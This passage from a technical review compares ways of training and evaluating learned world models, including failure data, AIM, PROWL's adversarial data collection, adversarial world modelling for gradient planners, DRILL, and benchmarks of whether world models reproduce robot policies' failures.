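Adding failures to the data raised success by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The last step added another 0.6 to 2.7. It pairs each successful clip with the failed clip of the same task that looks most like it, close to the moment when the failure began. An extra loss then pushes the two predicted futures apart until the distance between them, $d$, reaches a margin $m = 0.7$:

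$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; m - d)$$

The matched pairs matter because a failed grasp may differ from a good one by a few millimetres, which barely changes an ordinary prediction loss. Liu and colleagues tested whether plain prediction error or similarity to the goal could separate successes from failures in a model that had trained on failures. Both performed at chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.50, while the distance they trained with the matched pairs reached 0.85. Training on failures was therefore not enough to make the model's errors a useful signal, which is a problem for any method that relies on raw latent error.

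On a physical robot, the full method succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, and two existing policies each succeeded in 7 of 60. This difference could easily be due to chance.

### Rewarding actions whose effects are visible

Bateman and colleagues keep the world model's training loss and change what the data-collecting policy is rewarded for. Their method, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), leaves the world model's errors out of the reward. It looks for actions that are rare in the existing data and have recognisable consequences. In simplified form, the reward is

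$$r(s,a,s') = \log\frac{q(a \mid s, s')}{\beta(a \mid s)} - \log d(s)$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, $q(a \mid s, s')$ is the probability one would assign to $a$ after seeing the next state $s'$, and $d(s)$ is how often the data visit $s$.

Suppose experts push a block left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and the result always shows which way they pushed, so $q = 1$. The first term is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ for a left push and $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ for a right push. If the action has no visible effect, the next state gives no information about it, so $q = \beta$ and the term is zero. A noisy television therefore scores zero on the first term unless the agent controls it. The second term may still be high for the television, because every screen of random pixels looks new.

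AIM starts from 3,000 expert episodes of Push-T and collects 500 more in five rounds. In each round, it fits networks to estimate $q$, $\beta$ and $d$, trains a policy that favours high-reward actions but stays close to the existing data, and records 100 episodes. This constraint serves the same purpose as PROWL's anchor. Bateman and colleagues mapped the reward and found high values outside the normal workspace, where an unconstrained policy would probably have gone.

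They compared AIM with several other ways of collecting 500 episodes, including random play and agents that teach themselves a range of distinct skills. The table shows two of the alternatives, recovery data and curiosity. Recovery data alternate between the expert and a random walk, so they show the expert correcting mistakes. The curious agent uses a method called ICM, which rewards it when its own small prediction network is wrong about the block's position. The table reports the 33-step accuracy described earlier, for the block as well as the pusher, on trajectories from the weak policy and from the one that pushes the block away.

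| Training data | Pusher, weak policy | Block, weak policy | Pusher, push-away | Block, push-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 curiosity | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
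| 3,000 recovery | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.276 |

AIM was far better for the pusher, which the actions control directly. For the block, it did about as well as recovery data and curiosity on the weak policy's trajectories and worse than both on the push-away ones. Curiosity improved results for the block but gave worse results for the pusher than adding no new data, probably because its reward concerned only the block.

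In the last row, a model trained on 3,000 episodes of an expert interrupted by random movements did better than one trained on 300,000 pure expert episodes in three of the four columns, and about equally well in the fourth. Collecting this data needs an expert policy and a simple script, but no search for errors.

The comparison with curiosity does not isolate the effect of the reward, because AIM's policy also had to stay close to the existing data and the curious agent's did not. The curious agent's poor result may come from lacking this constraint. In the same study, AIM scored 0.483 for the pusher on the weak policy's trajectories with only the first term of its reward, 0.481 with only the second, and 0.485 with both. It scored 0.526 when it fitted its reward networks once instead of five times. Since the exact reward made so little difference, staying close to the expert data may account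 for much of the gain. Also, only one model was trained on each dataset.

Bateman and colleagues found that random actions worked best in a small grid world called Four Rooms when episodes could start anywhere. Random actions did much worse when every episode began in the same place, and in Push-T they soon stopped helping. These results agree with Güzel and colleagues' argument that targeted collection becomes more valuable as the number of possible actions grows. They support targeted collection in general, but not adversarial search in particular.

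### What each method costs

The methods differ more in what they require than in the amount of data they collect.

| Method | New data | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | None | Labels that group the recordings |
| Human play | 50 episodes per task | A person and a way to control the agent |
| Interrupted expert | 3,000 episodes | An expert policy and a script |
| Perturbed replays | Failures, 10% of the fine-tuning data | A simulator that can restore recorded scenes |
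| Curiosity from the model's own signals | 50 episodes per task | A live environment and planning inside the model |
| AIM | 500 episodes | A live environment and repeated training of reward networks and policies |
| PROWL | One episode per iteration | A resettable environment, reinforcement learning, and repeated scoring of the buffer |

PROWL can measure an error only after acting, so it uses up an episode even when the model predicted it well. This matters little in Minecraft, where an episode takes seconds and a new world needs only a new seed, but on a physical robot someone would have to reset the scene after each attempt. Curiosity based on the model's own signals wastes fewer trials because it compares many imagined sequences and carries out only the most promising one. But those signals can be wrong about which predictions are bad, while PROWL measures the true error.

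Robots can also collect data without human supervision, though this still takes robot time. In *PlayWorld* (2026), general-purpose robot policies play with objects on their own and a world model learns from the recordings. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that such play can include contacts, failures and recoveries that are rare in curated data, but may lack any purposeful task. It recommends combining play with demonstrations.

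### The missing comparisons

Five of these studies compared sources of data directly. Güzel and colleagues compared an adversary with ordinary play in Minecraft, and Hansen and Wang compared curiosity with random, expert and human data. Bateman and colleagues compared AIM with curiosity, recovery data and other ways of exploring, and both robotics projects compared training with and without failures. Each study used a different model, environment and measure of success, so we can't rank the methods by comparing gains across studies.

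No study has tested PROWL against rebalanced recordings, human play, deliberately collected failures, AIM, or curiosity from the model's own signals. Human play would be an especially useful comparison because it gave the best rollouts of any single data source in Hansen and Wang's experiment, and because PROWL's world model began with recordings of just one Minecraft task.

A scripted baseline would take even less compute. The labels for key and camera combinations in Güzel and colleagues' study allow 384 kinds of behaviour. Playing each for one 24-frame window takes under eight minutes of game time, compared with about five minutes of play in PROWL's full buffer. Some labels combine keys that cancel out, such as forward and back, and a script would need many starting places to show the effects of the rest. But if the adversary mainly helps by finding unusual button combinations, a script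 that plays every labelled combination might find most of the unusual ones without reinforcement learning.

A fair test would start every method from the same pretrained model, give each the same number of new episodes and training steps, and repeat each run with several random seeds. The test clips should not come from any of the sources of training data, because Hansen and Wang's results changed with the policy that produced the test clips. Clips of human play, random play and scripted combinations, each in new worlds, would show whether the adversary helps generally or only on the kind of behaviour it produces.

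## Do better predictions lead to better plans and policies?

People want accurate world models mostly to get better plans and policies, but the bound on regret only loosely connects a model's accuracy to the quality of those plans and policies. Güzel and colleagues tested PROWL's models only on prediction. In studies that plan or train policies inside a world model, accuracy often helps, but a model with lower error can produce worse plans. The outcome depends on how the planner searches and on which details the model gets wrong.

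### The gap between predicted and real outcomes

A planner chooses the actions whose predicted result lies nearest to the goal. Agrawal and colleagues execute those actions in a simulator and measure the difference between the true and the predicted distance, which they call the model-simulator gap:

$$\Delta = \| E(o_{H+1}) - z_{\text{goal}} \|_2^2 - \| \hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}} \|_2^2$$

If the model predicts that a plan will end at a distance of 0.1 and it really ends at 0.9, the gap is 0.8. A gap of zero doesn't mean the plan is good, since a plan that is predicted to end at 0.9 and does so also has no gap.

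Gradient descent is especially good at finding model errors to exploit. A plan for the block-pushing task Push-T consists of 50 numbers. Suppose that, because of a model error, the predicted distance to the goal changes by 0.1 per unit of each number, although these changes make no difference in the real task. Moving every number by 0.02 in a random direction changes the prediction by about 0.014, because most of the changes cancel. Moving each one by 0.02 in the direction the gradient indicates lowers the prediction by 0.1, about seven times as much, but the plan is no better in reality. A planner that samples action sequences at random is less likely to line up all 50 changes.

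### Two ways to retrain the model

Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies on DINO-WM, the model that predicts image features. In one, online world modelling, gradient descent plans a route between the start and end of a recorded trajectory. A simulator executes the plan, the encoder turns the true observations into latent states, and the world model trains on the result. As in PROWL, the model learns the true outcomes of actions chosen by a planner that exploits its errors.

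Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It nudges each recorded latent state and action in the direction that most increases the model's error, and then trains the model on the nudged input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a,\; \|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \epsilon_z} \big\| f_\theta(E(o_t)+\delta_z,\; a_t+\delta_a) - E(o_{t+1}) \big\|_2^2\right]$$

The limits $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_z$ apply separately to each number in the action and the latent state. Finding the exact maximum error within them would be slow, so the method takes one step. It starts from a random nudge within the limits, moves each number by $1.25\,\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the error, and cuts off any excess. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a starting nudge of 0.005 to a number that should rise grows to 0.03, and the method cuts it back to 0.02. The extra step doubles the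 number of backward passes in training.

The training target $E(o_{t+1})$ stays the same although the action has changed, so it is slightly wrong for the nudged action. Training on it smooths the model's predictions by teaching it that a tiny change in the input should barely change the outcome, which would be false for large nudges. On Wall, the task of passing through an opening, success fell when the limit on the latent nudges was too large.

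The table shows results over 50 trials per task. The first four rows are success rates in per cent. Rope and Granular, where a robot arm pushes a rope or a pile of particles into shape, have a similarity score out of 100. CEM is the cross-entropy method.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, online | Gradient planner, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
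| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Granular | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Adversarial training improved the gradient planner on all six tasks, and the planner then matched or nearly matched CEM in about a tenth of the planning time. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories made no difference on Push-T and Wall. A 16-point gain over 50 trials is only borderline evidence for a single task, but gains on all six tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

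It is less clear that the nudges caused all of the gain. The online version trained on 6,000 trajectories for Push-T, and the adversarial version on 20,000. On Wall, both used 1,920, but the adversarial version went through them twice. Agrawal and colleagues also varied the size of the nudges on Wall and report stable results for all sizes from 0 to 0.2. Their grid included zero for both the state and the action, which amounts to ordinary extra training on the original recordings. Taken literally, the results mean that such training might produce much of the improvement on that task.

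### Is coverage or the search to blame?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that poor coverage is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data and compute will not be enough to make gradient-based planning work. Their main evidence is that the gap did not shrink when online world modelling added data from the states the planner visits. However, they measured the gap on PointMaze, where the same retraining raised success from 68% to 88%. Either the gap predicts success poorly or the extra data helped in some other way.

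Their explanation is that the planner needs accurate slopes, which training on next states does not guarantee. For example, a model's predicted distance might be off by $0.01\sin(100x)$, where $x$ is one of the numbers in the plan. The error never exceeds 0.01, but the error in the slope reaches $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. If the true slope is 0.5, the gradient will often point the wrong way. More recordings would reduce the prediction error without necessarily removing the ripples. In Push-T, the plots of predicted distance became smoother after adversarial training but not after online training.

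A different planner can also succeed where the first one failed, using the same model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, goal measure and computing budget would have avoided it. DINO-WM reads actions in blocks of five, and in its Push-T training data the five are usually similar. The standard CEM planner draws them independently, so they tend to cancel out, and the average action in a block has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, compared with 0.89 in the data. The planner therefore seldom tries a long, steady push.

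Yin and colleagues changed the planner to sample one action per block and repeat it five times. Across three models and three tasks, this cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures came from the planner's search. With DINO-WM, failures fell from 28 to 10 in 450 episodes, so the model made failure unavoidable in at most 2.2% of episodes. On the Wall task, the new planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing the model's predictor with a newer one removed 2.

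Limited coverage in the training data may still be a cause. Yin and colleagues count it as a search error both when the planner overlooks a good plan and when it tries actions unlike the training data that the model overrates. Repeated actions look more like the training data, so some of the gain from using them may come from keeping the model close to what it was trained on. A model trained on broader data might also have handled the jittery plans.

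Hansen and Wang, who attribute hallucination to poor coverage, studied a different situation:

| | Agrawal and colleagues | Hansen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | The same tasks as in training | Ten tasks absent from training |
| What is unfamiliar | Action sequences that the planner tries | The scenes themselves |
| Encoder | Frozen, pretrained on a wide range of images | Trained on 200 simulated tasks |
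| Planner's aim | Reach a goal image, by gradient descent | Earn a high predicted reward |
| What helped | Altering existing recordings | 50 new episodes per task |

The two results are compatible. Hansen and Wang's tokenizer reconstructed the wrong maze, and perturbing existing recordings cannot add the missing walls. DINO-WM represented its scenes well enough for CEM to solve 92% of the Push-T trials, so the remaining failures came largely from the search. The disagreement is over how far each claim extends, since Hansen and Wang's data don't establish that coverage explains every planning failure, and online training made no difference on only two tasks, which is too few to conclude that planner data never help.

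### Unfamiliar inputs and the size of the error

Unlike those two studies, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) changed how a familiar task looks. Its software platform alters colours, sizes, shapes and physics in a range of simulated environments. The paper tested three latent world models trained on expert recordings of Push-T. In each trial, the planner started from a recorded state and had to reach the state 25 steps later in the same recording.

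Starts and goals come from expert play in the first row of the table and from random play in the others. Each of the last six rows changes one feature of the scene.

| Test (success, %) | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert play | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Random play | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Agent's colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Colour of the fixed T-shaped marker | 14 | 10 | 20 |
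| Agent's size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Much of the drop in performance came from the change to random play, which lowered LeWorldModel's score by 43 points before any colour changes. Recolouring the background then lowered it from about 51% to 6%. The marker's colour affected two of the three models, even though the marker has no effect on the physics. PLDM's score did not fall when the agent changed shape, and DINO-WM already performed so badly on random play that most further changes made little difference.

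Maes and colleagues then checked whether prediction error explains the failures. For LeWorldModel and PLDM, they ran 256 trials in each of four settings: expert training recordings, new expert recordings, random play, and random play with every feature varied. Errors rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting, successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the error, are the main cause of failure.

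In the experiment, average error rose in the settings where planning got worse, so it gives some warning that a setting is hard, but it does not show which plans will fail. Goals taken from random play may also be harder to reach, whatever the model. In adversarial training, an agent like PROWL's controls only the player and can't change how the world looks. Covering changes in appearance would therefore require an environment that varies them, as MAC and WAKER vary layouts and terrain.

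A fifth approach in their comparison, TD-MPC2, succeeded in only 12% of Push-T trials when it learned from expert recordings alone. Its policy soon led to latent states outside the training data. But it matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on most of a set of control tasks where it could collect its own data as it learned. The tasks differ, so this only suggests that data from the policy's own behaviour can matter a great deal.

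### Which errors change the choice of action?

Total error is an average over everything the model predicts, but a decision may depend on very little of it. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only six of the twelve numbers that describe the state affect this task; the others include the position of a wandering distractor. They added noise to a perfect model in varying amounts and places, and used the same planner with every resulting model.

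Two of these models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only in the irrelevant numbers succeeded in 97% of episodes, as often as a perfect model, while the one with most of its error in the relevant numbers succeeded in 37%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers, weighted by how much each one affects the value of a state. The ranking of the models reversed in a second task, where a previously irrelevant colour indicates which of two goals is safe.

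The planner in this experiment used only the relevant numbers, so it was guaranteed to ignore the others. In practice, the weights would have to be estimated from a learned model, which did not work well. The experiment shows that the location of an error can matter far more than its size, but it does not give a practical way to find the errors that matter.

Planning also depends on comparisons between actions. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, start a simulator from the same state many times, try a different action sequence each time, and split the model's error into two parts:

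$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^K \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar e\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^K \|e_j - \bar e\|^2$$

Here $e_j$ is the predicted outcome minus the true one for sequence $j$, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors over all $K$ sequences. The first part is an error common to every action, and the second is an error in how the outcomes differ from one another.

A model with lower prediction error can lead to a worse choice of action. If two actions lead to positions 1 and 2 and the goal is at 3, the second action is better. A model that predicts −4 and −3 is 5 too low for both actions, a squared error of 25, but still picks the second. A model that predicts 1.6 and 1.4 has a squared error of only 0.36 but picks the first. An error shared by both actions can also lead to the wrong choice. A model that predicts 6 and 7 is 5 too high for both, which gives the same squared error of 25, and it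 picks the first action.

Min and colleagues tested four types of model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 action sequences per state. They split each model's prediction error into a part common to all action sequences from a state and a part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, replacing only the predicted differences between actions with the true ones ranked the sequences better than replacing only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate test that executed the actions chosen using LeWorldModel, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. They then trained models with six different objectives, in 72 runs. Some objectives improved the predicted differences between actions, but they could not confirm any gain in planning success over ordinary training.

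On the paper's cube-moving task, even giving the planner the true outcomes did not help. Distance to the goal in latent space barely tracked the cube's real distance from its target, so better predictions could not have made the planner choose well. In an extreme case from the same paper, removing a term that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states spread out lowered its prediction error by four orders of magnitude, because the states collapsed and became trivial to predict, but planning success fell on every task.

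*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a related problem in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom task. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three saved versions of the model, the more accurate ones did better at short range, but the least accurate did best at long range. The paper's explanation is that the planner's objective could not use what the model had learned.

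### Training the model for the policy

A more direct approach is to train the world model for the policy's success. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, apply this to robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The policy practises in a video world model. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\phi$ for the world model's, $W_\phi$ for the world model and $\hat J$ for the imagined return, one such update gives

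$$\theta^+(\phi) = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \hat J(\pi_\theta; W_\phi)$$

Kang and colleagues then change $\phi$ to raise the return of the updated policy in a high-quality simulator, $J(\pi_{\theta^+(\phi)})$. The full method calculates how a small change in the world model would alter the policy's update, and needs 30 simulator runs per step. Another version takes less compute and needs no simulator runs. It keeps the pixel loss but weights each recorded transition by how often the policy visits such states, how much better than average the action was, and the model's confidence. The weight is negative for worse-than-average actions, so the model may learn to predict those transitions less accurately.

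The table shows the policies' average success over five sets of simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. All rows use the same starting policy.

| Training of the world model | Policy's success (%) | One-step pixel error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (WMPO) | 59.4 | 8.4 |
| Reward for correct predictions (RLVR-World) | 64.7 | 7.2 |
| DRILL, weighted loss | 69.6 | 9.3 |
| DRILL, full method | 72.5 | 9.8 |
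| RLVR-World, then full DRILL | 75.5 | 8.6 |

The full method raised success by 13.1 points over WMPO, although its pixel error was 17% higher. Kang and colleagues present this as evidence that pixel accuracy is the wrong target, but their table also shows accuracy helping. RLVR-World cut pixel error by 14% and raised success by 5.3 points, and starting DRILL from that model gave lower error and higher success than DRILL alone. Accuracy seems useful in general, but it can help more in the places that affect the policy's learning.

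The full method's extra simulator runs come from the same simulators that score the final policies, which gives it an advantage. This can't explain all of the gain, since the weighted loss used no extra runs and still gained 10.2 points. A second limitation, which matters more for general-purpose models, is that the weights depend on the current policy. When Kang and colleagues froze them at an early stage, success fell by 4.3 points. DRILL therefore produces a model for one policy and its tasks, whereas WAKER aims for a model that will work on tasks not yet specified. All of the DRILL results come from simulation.

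Policies trained in imperfect video models can still work on physical robots. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy inside a video model with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, using the language model GPT-4o to judge whether each imagined attempt had succeeded. They compared the result with the original policy, which had only imitated recordings, and with the same original policy after reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator. The table gives success rates on a real robot, in per cent.

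| Task | Imitation only | Conventional simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

Training in the generated videos beat training in the conventional simulator on three of the four tasks, even though the videos had visible flaws. The conventional simulator had digital copies of these exact scenes, while the world model's training tasks did not include those scenes. But the two methods used different rewards, so the result does not isolate the effect of simulation quality.

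Sharma and colleagues also retrained the world model on about 100 real attempts per task, which is similar to online world modelling. The policy's success at closing the drawer then rose to 95%. It had already reached 100% after practising in the original world model from the test scene's first image, though it did worse on other tasks, so the new data may not be the cause of the improvement.

### Do world models reproduce a policy's failures?

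A world model used to test policies must show when they fail, and ideally how. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models and in a reference environment. Their main tests use RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 attempts for each pairing of task and policy. They also compared the reference environment with itself to measure how much results vary by chance.

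One test sorts failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. Another records the stage at which the attempt failed. The table compares the reference rerun with DW05, the world model whose success rates agreed most closely with the reference. The correlations are across the five policies, averaged over tasks.

| Measure | Reference rerun | DW05 |
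|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.942 | 0.597 |
| Correlation of failures at each stage | 0.903 | 0.052 |
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type (points) | 6.1 | 15.9 |

The other six models predicted success rates and failure types less accurately than DW05, and none had a stage correlation above 0.1. In a task where a robot arranges blocks by size, 66% of one policy's real attempts failed while grasping the small block. In the DreamDojo world model, 6% failed while grasping it and 46% while placing it, so a developer who trusted the model would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

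These correlations are far below the 0.989 that Jeon and colleagues reported for their world model, but that figure is for overall scores across eight policies. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies on each task separately, where the differences between policies are smaller and noisier. A world model may rank policies well overall but unreliably on individual tasks.

The last test uses pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate changes by at least 30 percentage points. For example, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. For this pair, four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Across all 60 pairs and all the models, 95.2% of the predicted changes were smaller than the real ones. That percentage partly reflects how the pairs were chosen,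 since no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The average error in the predicted change is better evidence. It was 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and the kind of change, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for the reference rerun.

### When prediction error is a usable stand-in

Comparisons of prediction error are most informative when the models share an encoder and a training objective and differ only in their data. WAKER's models did, and those with lower worst-case error generally gave better policies. Comparisons between models with different encoders or objectives are much weaker evidence, as the collapsed version of LeWorldModel shows. Even when models share the same design, lower error can fail to improve planning. In Hansen and Wang's study, random play greatly improved the predicted video but didn't help the planner.

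A large difference in error is also a better guide to planning performance than a small one. If a tokenizer cannot reconstruct the scene, its error must fall before planning can work. When CEM already solves 92% of the trials, reducing the error by a few per cent may not help, and improving the search may help more. The error should be measured over as many steps as the planner looks ahead, and on the things the task depends on.

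By these standards, PROWL's comparison with its matched-compute baseline is reasonable, because both models share an encoder and an objective. But the test clips show only one action sequence from each starting point, so they can't be used to check whether the model ranks alternative actions correctly. A better test could play a few hundred different action sequences in Minecraft from the same saved state, then check whether the adversarially trained model identifies the sequences that come closest to a goal in the game more often than the baseline does.
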